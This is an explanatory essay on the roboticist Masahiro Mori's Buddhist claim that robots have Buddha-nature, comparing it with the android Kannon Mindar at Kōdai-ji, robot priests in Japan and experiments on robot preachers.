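# Masahiro Mori's claim that robots have Buddha-nature, and robots in Japanese Buddhist practice

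## What did Mori mean by saying that robots have Buddha-nature?

Masahiro Mori (1927–2025) was a Japanese roboticist and lay Buddhist who argued in a 1974 book that robots have Buddha-nature. In Mahāyāna Buddhism, the main branch in East Asia, Buddha-nature (*busshō* in Japanese) means the capacity for awakening, or the awakened nature itself. Mori held that rocks and rivers also have it, and he drew from this a teaching about how people should treat the things they build. Writers now bring up his claim when they discuss robots that do a priest's work, Buddhist memorial services for Sony's robot dog AIBO, and Mindar, an android that the Kyoto temple Kōdai-ji has presented since 2019 as Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion (a bodhisattva seeks awakening for the sake of all others). Such practices may rest on a doctrine that Mori shared with many other Japanese Buddhists, or may only resemble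 his ideas, so showing that he influenced them requires separate evidence.

Mori studied electrical engineering at Nagoya University and defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Tokyo in 1959 (Jennifer Robertson, *No Place for Robots*, 2020). He became professor of control engineering at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 1969 and founded Robocon, a robot-building contest for students that Japanese television has broadcast since 1988 (Institute of Science Tokyo, *Obituary*, 2025). He died on 12 January 2025, aged 97. Most readers abroad know him for a short 1970 essay on the "uncanny valley", in which he advised designers to stop short of a fully human likeness.

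Mori gave more than one account of how he came to Buddhism. In an interview published by Paré and Grimaud (2012), he said that colleagues dismissed robots as toys, and that around 1970 he set up a small institute with people who did not. They named it after *jizai*, a Buddhist word for freedom. One year they held their end-of-year party at a temple and spent it meditating. The priest asked whether they knew what freedom was and told them to start by studying it. The scholar of religion Takeshi Kimura (2015), in *Hybridity of Robotics and Buddhism*, reports that Mori had an earlier motive. As an engineering student, he took to heart the complaint that engineers have no philosophy. Schodt (2020), in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, adds that Mori leaned towards Rinzai Zen, a school that trains students with riddles, and used Buddhism mainly to make people's thinking more flexible. When Schodt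 first met him, in 1986, Mori set fire to a marker pen and said it was really a lamp.

The book of 1974 became *The Buddha in the Robot* in English. Its Japanese title, which translates as *Masahiro Mori's Introduction to Buddhism*, describes it better, since Mori uses machines there to explain a religion. The magazine *Tricycle* printed an adapted version of the main chapter in 2023 as *Does a Robot Have Buddhanature?*

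### From sentient beings to "all things"

A young man had asked Mori whether the Buddha-nature is in the head, the heart or somewhere else in the body. Mori begins his answer by citing the Buddha's statement that "all things" have Buddha-nature. He reasons that all things include rocks, trees and bacteria, so the machines he and his colleagues make must have it too.

The Mahāyāna *Nirvana Sutra* contains the older, narrower formula that all sentient beings, meaning those that feel, have Buddha-nature, and one passage expressly excludes walls, tiles and stones. East Asian Buddhists extended Buddha-nature to insentient things. The Chinese monk Zhanran defended this view in the eighth century, and Buddhistdoor's *Does Artificial Intelligence Have Buddha-nature?* cites texts from the East Asian canon in which insentient beings "are buddha-nature" or "become buddhas". Scholars call this idea the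 Buddhahood of insentient things.

Dōgen (1200–1253), who founded the Sōtō school of Zen in Japan, took this idea furthest. He reread the *Nirvana Sutra*'s "all sentient beings have Buddha-nature" as "all existence is Buddha-nature". If things *are* Buddha-nature rather than *having* it, there is no need to ask where they keep it, as the young man did. Dōgen also wrote that earth, grass, trees, walls, tiles and pebbles all carry out the activity of a buddha. A member of the Zen community Treeleaf quoted this passage when its priests discussed Mori's chapter online in *Do Robots have Buddha Nature?* (2023).

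Mori's summary of Dōgen's text is a free paraphrase of a lecture by Yuian Iwasawa, but the doctrine itself doesn't depend on that lecture. Anyone who accepts that a roof tile has Buddha-nature has no reason to deny it to a robot, although the older formula gives no grounds for including robots unless they can feel.

In a famous koan, one of the riddles on which Rinzai Zen students meditate, a monk asks the Chinese master Zhaozhou whether a dog has Buddha-nature. By the formula the answer should be yes, but Zhaozhou says "no" (*mu* in Japanese). Teachers use this reply to stop students from thinking of Buddha-nature as something one possesses. Mori answered more directly. Kimura quotes him recalling that he had wondered since childhood why dogs are shaped as they are, that this stopped puzzling him once he began designing robots, and that he could then declare that dogs too have Buddha-nature.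 Some thirty years later he wrote that robots have it as a matter of course.

### The argument from machines

Mori remarks that he can't remember ever putting anything called a Buddha-nature into a robot. He takes from Dōgen the idea that Buddha-nature has no physical form and fills the whole of a thing and every part of it, rather than being an organ or component. He then says both that everything consists of Buddha-nature and that Buddha-nature is the principle or law by which everything moves, without separating the two ideas. His engineering examples are almost entirely about the second.

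Mori's claim that robots have Buddha-nature relies on emptiness, the teaching that nothing has a fixed, independent essence and that things arise only in dependence on other things. He explains it with a globe, on which the ocean surrounds the land and the land also surrounds the ocean, though people usually think of only lakes as surrounded by land. Land and ocean each depend on the other to be what they are.

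Mori's next example is the car. A driver turns the wheel and feels in charge, but on the way to work one day it occurred to Mori that the car did nothing unless his hands and feet moved in particular ways, so he could just as well say that the car was driving him. He expects the objection that a more automatic machine would not require such movements, and he imagines a door that opens when a person thinks "open". He replies that the person must still think the command, so the machine now controls the mind.

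That reply is weak. People also have to lift their feet to climb a staircase, but nobody would say that the staircase controls them. Control usually involves a goal, and only the driver has a destination. But Mori needs only the weaker claim that a car and driver on the road work as one system, and that starting from the driver is one of several possible ways to describe it.

The thermostat is a much better example of this. It switches the heating on when the room gets cold and off when the room is warm enough. One can say that the thermostat governs the room's temperature or that the temperature governs the thermostat. Mori concludes that thermostat, heater and air function as a unit, and that people look for a controller because they have separate words for the parts. This is ordinary control theory, Mori's own subject. Borody (2013), in *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist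 Inspired Concept of "The Uncanny Valley"*, reports that Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the founding work on feedback in animals and machines, entranced Mori when it came out in Japanese in 1961. Each part's state in a feedback loop does depend on the others, but somebody outside the loop chose the desired temperature.

So Mori has to explain the will, and he uses the example of a robot he can build to look for a socket when its batteries run low. The robot appears to go there of its own free will, but Mori, as its designer, gave it its appetite for electricity. He writes that his own relation to the Buddha is the same, and that every movement of his hand and every blink is the result of the Buddha's will.

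The robot shows that purposeful behaviour doesn't prove an independent will, but it doesn't show that anyone gave human beings their will. Mori's comparison puts the Buddha in the designer's place, which makes the Buddha sound like a creator god. Jundo, the priest who founded Treeleaf, found the phrase "Buddha's will" somewhat deistic and asked whether Mori meant anything beyond the laws of nature. His fellow priest Kokuu took Mori to be saying that human creativity, too, arises from conditions everywhere and not from one person. Mori's other statements support Kokuu's reading. In the same passage he glosses "the Buddha" as "the emptiness", and he told Paré and Grimaud that the Buddha is the truth of the universe in human form. On that reading, Mori is claiming only that a robot's movements come from conditions outside it, and that a person's do too.

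In the last step of his argument, Mori reasons that if emptiness brings human beings into existence, it also brings into existence whatever they produce. A person's will comes from the Buddha, and so does the machine on which the person imposes it. In his view, then, "the buddhanature is operating the buddhanature" in reality.

Mori hardly needed to appeal to the robot's maker. A robot arises from metal, current and drawings, so it is empty in the Buddhist sense whoever built it. The argument depends on equating emptiness with Buddha-nature. A sceptic can accept the examples of the car, the thermostat and the hungry robot, and agree that nothing exists on its own, without calling this interdependence an awakened nature. That further step requires a religious premise that many Mahāyāna Buddhists hold but that no machine could demonstrate.

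In a 2013 book, Mori explained the idea further using the Buddhist term *saṃskāra*, which he took to mean the formative force at work throughout the universe. According to Kimura, Mori compared this force to electricity. Electrical appliances vary widely, but they run on a few effects, such as heating, magnetism and discharge, and electricity is behind them all. Natural and artificial things likewise come from one force and differ only in complexity. Kimura says he was baffled by Mori's related saying that an animal is a machine with no gaps in it, and came to suspect that his own understanding of emptiness was at fault.

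### If Buddha-nature operates the machine, what is left for people to do?

Mori tells his readers that they must not think of themselves as operating machines, then advises them on how to behave towards machines. He seems to deny human agency and rely on it in the same chapter. If the Buddha wills every blink, it is unclear who has failed when a driver causes a crash, or whom Mori is advising.

The best answer his text allows is that he accepts that people have a will but denies that it stands outside the web of conditions that produced it. Mori writes that the Buddha gave human beings a will and that they necessarily impose it on machines. The robot with the low battery really does go to the socket, even though someone designed it to. He also explains failure, in passages that Schodt quotes from elsewhere in the book. Human beings are so complicated that their parts do not all work together,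 and Mori follows Buddhist philosophy in tracing all evil to ignorance. If people were "running on all thousand wheels", they would have the wisdom of a buddha. Advice can then be one of the conditions that get a person's parts working together again.

This explains how people can go wrong, but not why a person who goes wrong is any less a working of Buddha-nature than one who goes right. The difficulty is much older than Mori. According to tradition, Dōgen went to China because no one could tell him why beings who already have Buddha-nature need to practise.

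### The ethics

Mori concludes that people perfect their own Buddha-nature by respecting the Buddha-nature in other things. He says he learned this from robots.

Mori's argument starts with no longer judging things by how convenient they are to people. Carrion disgusts people but feeds hyenas. In dry summers, Tokyo residents worry about the level of Lake Okutama, their main reservoir, and then a typhoon fills it until the overflow sweeps houses away, though the water itself is the same. It is easier to see Buddha-nature in a dachshund that wags its tail than in a dog that snaps. The Buddha called his cousin Devadatta, who had tried to kill him, the benefactor who led him to enlightenment.

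Mori uses robots as an example because they are simple. When a person does something vile, others blame that person and begin to doubt that everyone has Buddha-nature. Mori thinks people can more easily see their own fault when a machine causes trouble. He therefore interprets car accidents and pollution as warnings to people who have forgotten the Buddha-nature in what they made. He sees typhoons and floods as warnings too.

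Some members of Treeleaf criticized Mori's passage about typhoons. Jundo doubted that anybody's attitude could prevent one, and another member wrote that he could no longer take Mori seriously after reading it. Kokuu defended the passage as advice to understand wind, water and how people contribute to extreme weather, for instance through car exhaust. Mori's wording is less precise than Kokuu's reading. Mori's rule holds up better for machines, because people design cars, drive them and burn the fuel. He counts himself among the builders, so he has their failings in mind as well as the driver's.

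Respecting machines still requires controlling them. Kimura quotes a 1974 warning from Mori that people now live with machines as powerful companions, and that human power multiplied by machine power needs a corresponding height of spirit to control it. Mori said it was religion's job to supply this. Kimura wonders whether Japanese Buddhism, which many people meet only at funerals, can do so. Later, Mori worried that technology had become too closely tied to greed. He called for a "step back" in which engineers would turn inward, free their minds from greed and then invent differently. His example was a boat that moves forward using the river's current, without an engine.

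In a 2019 television interview, which Marui (2022) annotated in *The Idea of Fusing Duality into Unity*, Mori again used the car as an example. He said that making or driving a car means harmonising the accelerator with the brake, and that any technical product can serve good or bad depending on whether people control their minds. Some engineers took up his ideas. Toru Takenaka, who developed the humanoid robot Asimo at Honda, names Mori as his teacher and recommends his philosophy to other robot builders in *Knowing to create a Robot*.

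The restraint Mori calls for applies to greed, not to building robots. In a 1987 letter translated by Schodt, Mori, the incoming chairman of the Robotics Society of Japan, told its members that "form is emptiness", the best-known line of the *Heart Sutra*, points to limitless robots that are both interesting and useful.

### The robot that is already enlightened

In a 2014 book, Mori wrote that a robot is an enlightened being just as it is, without the delusions of humans, and that giving it self-awareness would be an uncalled-for favour. Kimura opens his study by describing his bewilderment at this. Roboticists were trying to build something like self-awareness, but Mori, a pioneer of the field, thought it unnecessary and attributed enlightenment, the goal of Buddhist practice, to a machine that had never practised.

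Mori's reason is the Buddhist teaching of no-self. If the separate self is an illusion, then an engineer who gives a robot a self is giving it that illusion. The argument is consistent, but it makes "enlightened" mean very little when applied to a robot. A monk who wakes up has overcome delusion, whereas a robot without self-awareness never had any. In that sense a brick is enlightened too, and Mori would probably not have objected to that conclusion.

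Kimura reports that Mori also had a more practical reason for saying that robots have Buddha-nature. At Robocon, Mori watched teenagers become so absorbed in building a robot that they forgot themselves and were aware only of it. He compared this to meditation and to the teaching of the *Diamond Sutra*, and he called the robot a bodhisattva because it had led the children onto the Buddhist path. Kimura suspects that the students would hardly have followed this explanation. Mori described the same absorption to Paré and Grimaud, saying that whoever makes a thing becomes that thing and loses the feeling of self. In these stories, the robot benefits the person who builds it, without needing an inner life or preaching anything. In the later paper *Machine Connecting a Human to a Human* (2016), Kimura accordingly calls Mori's philosophy human-centred and distinguishes it from the Shinto or animist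 beliefs that Western writers tend to see behind Japanese robots.

### What the claim does not establish

Mori's claim that robots have Buddha-nature is not evidence that they have a soul or a conscious mind. When Kageki (2012) interviewed him for *An Uncanny Mind*, he said that no one can explain whether an object can bear a mind, and that he did not share a friend's belief that people could create one.

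Mori also does not give robots rights or rank them above other things. In his account, a sewing needle and a stone have Buddha-nature to the same degree as a robot. Borody interprets him as asking people to show humanoid robots the same compassion they owe to all living beings. That is a fair inference from the doctrine, but the emphasis on humanoids is odd, because Mori does not single them out in his chapter on Buddha-nature and mentions cars, wind and water alongside robots. He did not think that a robot could be defined. He told Kageki that robots are like Mount Fuji, which rises so gradually that nobody can say where it begins, and that a dishwasher might count as one.

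Someone can respect a robot in this way and still take it apart. Mori told Paré and Grimaud about a priest in a poor temple who chopped up a statue of the Buddha for firewood because a traveller was freezing, and said that this was closer to the spirit of Buddhism. When they asked whether one could then dismantle a robot if necessary, he laughed and said yes.

His teaching yields four questions that one can put to any temple or company that uses, worships or mourns a robot:

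- Does the practice respect the machine as a machine, or only for its resemblance to a person, a pet or a saint?
- Does it change the people who take part, as building a robot changed the students at Robocon?
- Does it leave the robot as it is, without trying to improve it into a person or a sage?
- Does it restrain greed, including the greed of those who make and sell the machine?

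## Does the android Kannon at Kōdai-ji express Mori's view?

The android, Mindar, expresses Mori's view only in part. One idea in its sermon is very close to Mori's claim that robots are already enlightened. But the temple's main reason for calling Mindar a bodhisattva differs from anything Mori argued, and the temple's head priest hopes to improve the robot in a way that Mori would have thought unnecessary. None of the people behind Mindar seems to have credited Mori.

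### The android and its sermon

Kōdai-ji, a Rinzai Zen temple founded in 1606, formed a committee in September 2017 to build an android Kannon. It worked with Hiroshi Ishiguro, an Osaka University roboticist known for lifelike androids, and Ishiguro's colleague Kōhei Ogawa did the engineering. The android, called Mindar, is 195 cm tall, according to Kōdai-ji's press release *The Unveiling of and Delivery of a Buddhist Sermon by Mindar* (2019). Silicone skin covers its head and hands. Compressed air moves its aluminium body, and its wires and motors are exposed. Mindar can blink, turn and put its hands together, but it can't walk.

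Sources disagree about the cost. Baffelli's *The Android and the Fax* (2021) puts the whole project at about ¥50 million, half of it for the robot. Buddhistdoor Global's *Kyoto Temple Unveils Android Version of Kannon Bodhisattva* gives about ¥100 million, which roughly matches the nearly one million dollars given in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*. The higher figures may include costs that Baffelli's leaves out.

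Baffelli, who studies Japanese religion, saw Mindar in January 2020. Tourists were queuing for the main temple, but only about ten people attended the android's performances in a hall beside the car park. Admission was free, though visitors had to book by fax. The sermon lasts about 25 minutes. The room goes dark except for the android, which introduces itself as Kannon and talks about impermanence, compassion and emptiness. People projected on the walls, played by temple staff, ask it questions and gradually come to understand the answers. Mindar turns towards them as they speak, and at the end it chants the Heart Sutra. The performance is prerecorded, so Mindar can't answer questions from the audience.

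Three Rinzai priests wrote the script, drawing on works by the scholar Hajime Nakamura and the Zen master Mumon Yamada. Osaka University did not contribute to the content, so any Buddhist ideas that the script shares with Mori probably did not come from the roboticists. One of the priests, Honda Dōryū, told Schodt that they had meant to concentrate on emptiness but found it too complex, so they decided to explain how understanding emptiness leads to compassion.

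In spring 2024 the temple's website still listed sermons twice a day at weekends. Whether they have continued into 2026 is unclear.

### Kannon "has transformed into a robot"

The head priest, Gotō Tenshō, gives his reasons in Kōdai-ji's *Android Kannon Mindar's Unlimited Evolutionary Potential*. He writes that many people think Buddhism exists only for funerals, and he blames priests for neglecting to teach. He had always wanted to hear the historical Buddha speak. In Kōdai-ji's *安卓普渡觀音「Mindar」闡述佛教之心*, a Chinese text about Mindar, he recalls trying some thirty years earlier to put the teachings of the Buddha and later masters into a computer. He gave up because the result was no different from reading scripture, and he believed that faith needs something to see and hear. Mori's book had been published about fifteen years before that attempt, so Gotō could have read it, but he explains his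 idea without referring to it.

The temple presents Mindar as a new stage in the history of Buddhist statues. According to Kōdai-ji's *The Essence of Buddhism as Expounded by the Android Kannon, Mindar*, statues first appeared about five hundred years after the Buddha's death and helped his teaching spread, but they had changed little in the two thousand years since. The temple wanted a statue that could move and talk.

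The same document also denies that the temple made an image of Kannon out of a robot. It says that "Kannon has transformed into a robot", and that the whole figure therefore had to be a machine, without religious clothing. The Japanese description, Kōdai-ji's *アンドロイド観音『マインダー』*, phrases this as a favour asked of Kannon, in the polite language that people use towards a superior. The idea comes from chapter 25 of the Lotus Sutra, which describes thirty-three forms that Kannon takes to help those who call for help. Mindar's sermon opens with the same explanation.

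The temple is not entirely consistent about this. It denies making an image, but ends the same document by celebrating the first Buddhist image to move and talk. In 2019 Gotō told the news agency AFP that a machine has no soul, and that scrap iron or a tree could serve as well. These statements can be reconciled if Kannon could just as easily become scrap iron and appears as a robot because a robot gets people's attention. On that reading, nothing about machines makes them especially suitable for a bodhisattva.

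Mori could have agreed with the remark about scrap iron, but his argument would not have led him to Mindar. Kannon's power to take many forms gives worshippers a reason to bow to this robot and not to the projectors on the ceiling. Universal Buddha-nature gives no such reason, because the projectors have it too. Mori did call the students' robots at Robocon bodhisattvas, but he did not claim that a particular bodhisattva had taken the form of a robot.

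### Who connects Mindar with Mori?

Baffelli makes the connection to Mori most directly. She interviewed Gotō and concluded that he regards people and machines as the same in their basic nature, because sentient and insentient things alike have Buddha-nature. In her reading, he does not think of robots as objects inhabited by spirits. She adds that Mori made a similar argument about Buddha-nature in 1974, but she does not report that Gotō had read Mori or mentioned him.

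The historian Odori (踊), in *ロボット・宗教・ジェンダー* ("Robots, Religion, Gender", 2022), also links Mindar to the Buddhahood of insentient things. He cites the Japanese saying that plants, trees and land all become buddhas, and supposes that this idea leads people to recognise Buddha-nature in an android. He offers this as likely background and does not quote anyone at the temple saying so.

The philosopher Gereon Kopf defends Mindar in an essay for Buddhistdoor, without mentioning Mori. He argues that a robot Kannon breaks no doctrine, because Mahāyāna Buddhism does not sharply separate the sacred from the ordinary world. Asking whether Mindar is divine makes little sense if all things have Buddha-nature, so Kopf asks how far it expresses that nature, and suggests judging this by whether it does what a bodhisattva does. The Vimalakīrti Sutra describes bodhisattvas who become food for the hungry,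 medicine for the sick and even a prostitute for people caught in sexual desire. Kopf sees no reason why a bodhisattva should not become a robot to teach millennials. He concludes that Mindar acts as a bodhisattva if its presence helps to liberate sentient beings.

Kopf's test is reasonable, but a good book on the Heart Sutra could also pass it. Kopf might accept that, and Mori probably would too. They differ on whether Buddha-nature comes in degrees. Kopf writes that statues, people and squirrels embody the Buddha to varying degrees, whereas Mori does not rank things this way.

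Schodt, who knew Mori, writes that Mori had no connection to the robot, although it seemed to illustrate his theories in several ways. Gotō, Ishiguro and Ogawa do not appear to have said publicly that Mori's Buddhist writings influenced them, and Mori does not appear to have commented on Mindar. The three may still have known those writings, but Gotō and the scriptwriters could have found everything they needed in the Lotus Sutra and their own Zen tradition.

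### An android without an "I"

The script comes closest to Mori's view on the subject of the self. The writers have Mindar say that an android is nearer to Buddhahood than people are because it has no attachments. It seeks nothing permanent in a changing world and is "not burdened with selfish concepts like I-me-mine". Mori called robots enlightened for much the same reason.

This likeness is still weak evidence of influence, since other Rinzai Buddhists had the same idea. Odori cites a 2018 book in which Mori reports a remark by Gotō Eizan, a master at the Rinzai temple Ryūtaku-ji (not the head priest of Kōdai-ji). Eizan told Mori that robots are enlightened from the start and that their Buddha-nature, unlike people's, is fully visible. Mindar's scriptwriters were also Rinzai priests and could have had the idea independently.

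Later in the sermon, Mindar takes back much of this advantage by telling the audience that a robot is not a sentient being and does not suffer, and that it "can never have the sympathetic heart" that people have. The script describes sympathy as a special power that only human beings have. This is a strange thing for Kannon to say, since compassion is what defines Kannon. If Kannon really has become this robot, either the statement is false or Mindar is speaking at that moment only as a machine.

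Honda told Schodt that the writers struggled to justify having a robot give a sermon, which is normally a priest's job. So they made the audience think about what people have that robots don't, concentrating on greed, hatred and delusion, for which people seem to have an endless capacity. According to Honda, someone who understands emptiness can feel for others and wish them happiness.

Mori also thought that people could learn about themselves from a machine, but he wanted them to notice what they have in common with it, while the sermon ends up stressing how they differ. His chapter gives no reason to think that a robot is deficient because it lacks feelings.

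### A sage that keeps improving

Gotō's hopes for Mindar are harder to reconcile with Mori's view. In Kōdai-ji's essay, Gotō writes that he had preached for more than forty years but began to feel his limits after turning 70. An android has no such physical limits, so it could go on finding better ways to guide people. At present Mindar says only what young priests put into it, but Gotō hopes it will one day become a "supreme teacher" with knowledge and wisdom of its own. His ultimate goal is to reproduce the historical Buddha as an android.

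Kōdai-ji's account of the sermon describes the goal as a state like that of the Buddha and others whose training allowed them to transcend suffering. But according to the sermon, a robot doesn't suffer, so Mindar has nothing to transcend. Someone would have to make it capable of distress before it could follow the Buddha's path. Mori's objection to giving robots self-awareness applies here too, because a robot gains nothing from acquiring the problems that Buddhism exists to cure.

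In the short term, Gotō wants only sermons that are easier to understand. He does not ask for self-awareness, and a machine might give better sermons without it. Mori encouraged his colleagues to build interesting and useful robots, so he had no reason to object to that aim. Gotō also admits that the people who worked on Mindar disagree about how it should develop. The conflict with Mori is over the larger hope that the robot itself will become wise. At Robocon, Mori saw students benefit from building robots, whereas Mindar's visitors only sit and listen.

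### The human face

Gotō told Baffelli that he had wanted Mindar to look as little like a human as possible. Ishiguro's team recommended a silicone face and hands to help viewers connect with the android, and he compromised. The temple itself explains that a human face can look at people, smile and show sadness.

Gotō's first preference was closer to Mori's. In his 1970 essay on the uncanny valley, Mori proposed that people warm to robots that look more humanlike, until a robot looks almost human and suddenly seems eerie. He drew this dip in affinity as deeper for things that move than for things that stay still. He told Kageki that the idea came from his childhood dislike of wax figures and a similar reaction to electronic prosthetic hands. Mindar's realistic parts are a moving face and a pair of hands. In the interview, Mori still advised designers to stop before the dip, and said he found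 a robot that looks exactly like a person uninteresting. He compared the risk to carving a Buddha statue, where one last touch of the knife may ruin the work.

Schodt calls the bare metal body a "seeming concession" to Mori's theory, but the temple gives a religious reason for it: Kannon became a machine, so the body had to look like one. Part of the design may also have come from Alter, an existing robot that Ishiguro had proposed as the prototype. Roboticists who build androids almost certainly know about the uncanny valley, but that would show only that Mori's design advice reached them, not that his Buddhism did. Mori also didn't treat the advice as a rule, since he told Kageki that it was fine for others to aim for a full likeness.

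The temple acknowledges that a human face on a machine's body makes some visitors uncomfortable at first, but says that more and more of them join their hands in prayer after the sermon. Some try to touch the android as if it were a friend. Other people object to the whole idea, including Buddhist priests who think a robot should not take over their work.

Baffelli examined comments that visitors wrote between March and May 2019, and found them generally very positive. Several mentioned the android's moving eyes and mouth, and one felt that it was alive. Others had arrived sceptical and were surprised by how warm they felt towards it. Many liked the explanation of emptiness, and some applied it to their own troubles. One critic thought the voice too young, and another could not see the android as Kannon. Some found the images distracting or the performance staged, and some regretted that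 they couldn't ask Mindar questions.

These comments come from people who chose to attend a much-publicised novelty in its first three months and then wrote about it. Baffelli does not count them and warns that the sample is too limited to show how people in general respond to such robots. Psychologists later questioned visitors, who found the android less credible than a human preacher. None of this shows whether the sermon changes how anyone lives, which would matter most to Mori. Good Morning America's *Robot 'deity' preaches Buddha's scripture in Japanese temple* does describe one regular visitor, Miyuki Tanaka, 62, who goes to the temple every week and has mood swings while caring for her elderly mother.

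## Do robots that perform a priest's work fit Mori's view?

Most robot priests fit Mori's view poorly. These machines chant, preach, advise or conduct rites in place of a human priest or beside one. They usually come as a finished service that leaves the people who receive it little to do. The best fit is a robot monk that a retired railway technician built from scrap for a temple in Hyōgo Prefecture. None of the builders seems to have credited Mori.

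### Praying by machine

Japanese Buddhists used machines in worship long before they had robots, as Rambelli (2018) shows in *Dharma Devices, Non-Hermeneutical Libraries, and Robot-Monks*. In the late fourteenth century, Zen monks brought to Japan the revolving sutra library, a bookcase on an axle that holds the whole Buddhist canon. People believed that turning it earned as much merit (religious credit that improves one's karma) as reading all the scriptures inside, so it served worshippers who couldn't read. An eighteenth-century automaton of the monk Hotei, made for temple festivals, still works. It moves for about fifty minutes until its fan opens to reveal a motto.

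Rambelli explains these devices through the Lotus Sutra's four ways of honouring a scripture: owning it, reading or chanting it, copying it and explaining it. Only explaining depends on what the text means, so machines can help with the other three. He thinks robot priests continue this history. If one robot can pray by the rites of several religions, the prayer matters far more than the person offering it. The drawback, he thinks, is that machines spread the words of Buddhism while the connection to their meaning weakens. The result may be only a Buddhist "atmosphere" that changes nobody's behaviour.

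But people had to do more with the older devices than they do with a robot priest. Somebody had to push the library round, and in premodern Japan people chanted the name of the Buddha Amida as they pushed. Mori used the Heart Sutra in a similar way, chanting it himself for whatever effect it had on him. In *The Metaphysical Can Opener* he recalls chanting its opening words while gargling, while stamping documents and when he was about to lose control of himself at the wheel.

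### Robots for hire

In May 1993 the journalist Ben Hills visited a funeral chapel in Yokohama for the *Sydney Morning Herald*. A bearded robot knelt at the altar, struck a small gong and moved its lips in time with recorded chants. It could pray by the rites of seven Buddhist sects, Shinto and two Christian denominations. Hideo Yoshino, the head of a construction company, had spent A$18 million on the chapel, and the robot cost nearly A$500,000. On each anniversary of a customer's death, it would descend from the ceiling and chant for half an hour.

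The anniversary chanting was free, but a grave in the cemetery behind the chapel cost A$44,000. The chapel's curator, Tohru Sakurai, told Hills that the company had built the robot to promote the cemetery and had sold 200 of the 1,300 plots since the chapel opened the previous October. Rambelli describes the robot's services as cheaper than a monk's, which is true only if the price of the grave is excluded. He also writes as though the robot were still working in 2018, but he relies on Hills's article, so it is unclear how long the chapel kept using it.

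In 2017, the plastics manufacturer Nissei Eco tried renting out a robot for funerals. It wrote chanting software for Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot, and showed the robot in a priest's robes at a funeral trade fair in Tokyo. Pepper recited sutras in a computerised voice and tapped a drum. Christian Today's *Religious robots* gives the price as ¥50,000 per funeral, against more than ¥240,000 for a human priest. The robot may be no cheaper for a short memorial service, because some priests charge about the same. Two years later, nobody had booked Pepper for a funeral.

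Nissei Eco's adviser, Michio Inamura, gave the shortage of priests as the reason for the service. As Japan's population ages and shrinks, temples receive less money from their communities and some priests take part-time jobs elsewhere, he said in The Daily Star's *Robot programmed to perform Buddhist funeral rites*. A robot could stand in when no priest was free. The shortage is worst in rural areas, where fewer young people want to take over a family temple. Ziegler's *Tempel in Japan kämpften mit KI-Mönchen gegen sinkende Mitgliederzahlen* (2026) reports that temples are still losing members and that "AI monks" are supposed to make them interesting again.

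The shortage is a good reason to want help, but it doesn't explain why the help should be a robot. A recording of a sutra would be much cheaper, yet few families use one at a funeral. This is also a difficulty for Rambelli's argument, because a recording would be enough if only the rite mattered. Mourners apparently also want somebody, or at least a figure, to perform it.

### The monk made of scrap

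The robot monk at Hōtoku-ji, a temple in Kakogawa, cost very little by comparison. According to Web Japan's *ROBO-MONK* (1999), Yoshihiro Motooka, then 65, made it from discarded items, including bicycle parts, a cassette recorder and a washing machine motor. It sits still until its sensors detect a worshipper, then chants a sutra and beats a wooden drum. The resident priest, Kyōjun Hanafusa, said that people enjoyed finding it there when they came to chant. When the temple took it away for repairs, people asked what was wrong with it. A neighbouring temple and a Shinto shrine also ordered robots from Motooka.

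Motooka's robot is a very good example of Mori's view. Motooka used parts that other people had thrown out, in keeping with Buddhist precepts against waste, and the worshippers still did their own chanting alongside the robot. In his 1987 letter to Japanese roboticists, Mori said that making robots could become a far greater source of "spiritual enjoyment". Motooka seems to have enjoyed the work, though he told reporters that the face was the hardest part. There is no report that he lost himself in it as the students at Robocon did, however, and some of the worshippers' fondness surely came from the robot's shaven head and large ears.

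### Is a priest without faults a better priest?

Robot priests have another attraction besides cost. Scholars of religion who have studied Pepper argue that they promise to remove human failings from Buddhism. A priest can be greedy, get tired or forget the words, whereas a robot has no desires that could spoil the rite. The promise makes most sense in a religion where performing a ritual correctly matters more than what the performer believes. Sakurai promoted the Yokohama robot this way, telling Hills that it never forgot an anniversary or made a mistake.

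Pepper fell short of this. It couldn't vary its tone, and because it couldn't grip anything, the ritual implements had to be tied to its arms. The same scholars also acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which is that a machine with no desires has nothing to renounce.

Like people who make the argument from purity, Mori said that robots are free of human delusions, but he drew a different conclusion. For him, the greed that needs attention is in people, and a robot that chants without greed does not make a greedy priest less greedy.

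Experiments suggest that listeners don't value a faultless preacher much. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues started from the theory that people adopt a religion partly because its leaders make sacrifices that would be pointless if those leaders didn't believe. A robot can't make a sacrifice like a monk's celibacy.

In their first study, they surveyed 398 visitors to Kōdai-ji over six weeks during the pandemic. The visitors had just heard either Mindar or a human priest. They paid each visitor ¥1,000 and invited them to give some of it to the temple. The share who gave something was 80% among those who had heard the priest and 68% among those who had heard Mindar. This gap was large among people who thought highly of human priests and negligible among those who did not. The share who gave the whole ¥1,000 did not differ significantly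 between the priest's listeners and Mindar's. Visitors rated the priest's credibility at 3.51 on a five-point scale and Mindar's at 3.12.

This study is weak evidence by itself. The researchers did not assign visitors to a preacher at random, and the two sermons differed. In Mindar's audience, 39% believed in God, compared with 62% of the priest's, but the difference in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier gifts.

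The second study fixed both problems. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers randomly assigned either a robot or a human to preach each day, and both delivered the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot gave less money, were less willing to hand out flyers, and found the temple less credible than those who heard the human. This is a concern for temples that hope robots will bring people back.

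In the third study, 274 people recruited online, mostly Christians, read a sermon that the researchers attributed to either a human preacher or an AI program. Readers who thought an AI had written it expected to feel less committed to their religion (5.41 on a ten-point scale, against 6.41 for those who thought a human had). The researchers traced this to the belief that an AI has less of a mind, which made it seem less credible and less likeable. The answers were hypothetical, and a researcher had in fact written the sermon.

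So people distrusted the machine because it lacked an inner life, while Mori thought it was better off without one. That doesn't refute him, since he never claimed that robots would make persuasive preachers. The studies also measured donations and stated intentions rather than whether anyone became less greedy or more attentive. They tested preaching rather than chanting, and Jackson and colleagues leave open whether people think a ritual works less well when a machine takes part, which a family hiring Pepper would want to know.

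### A robot that answers questions

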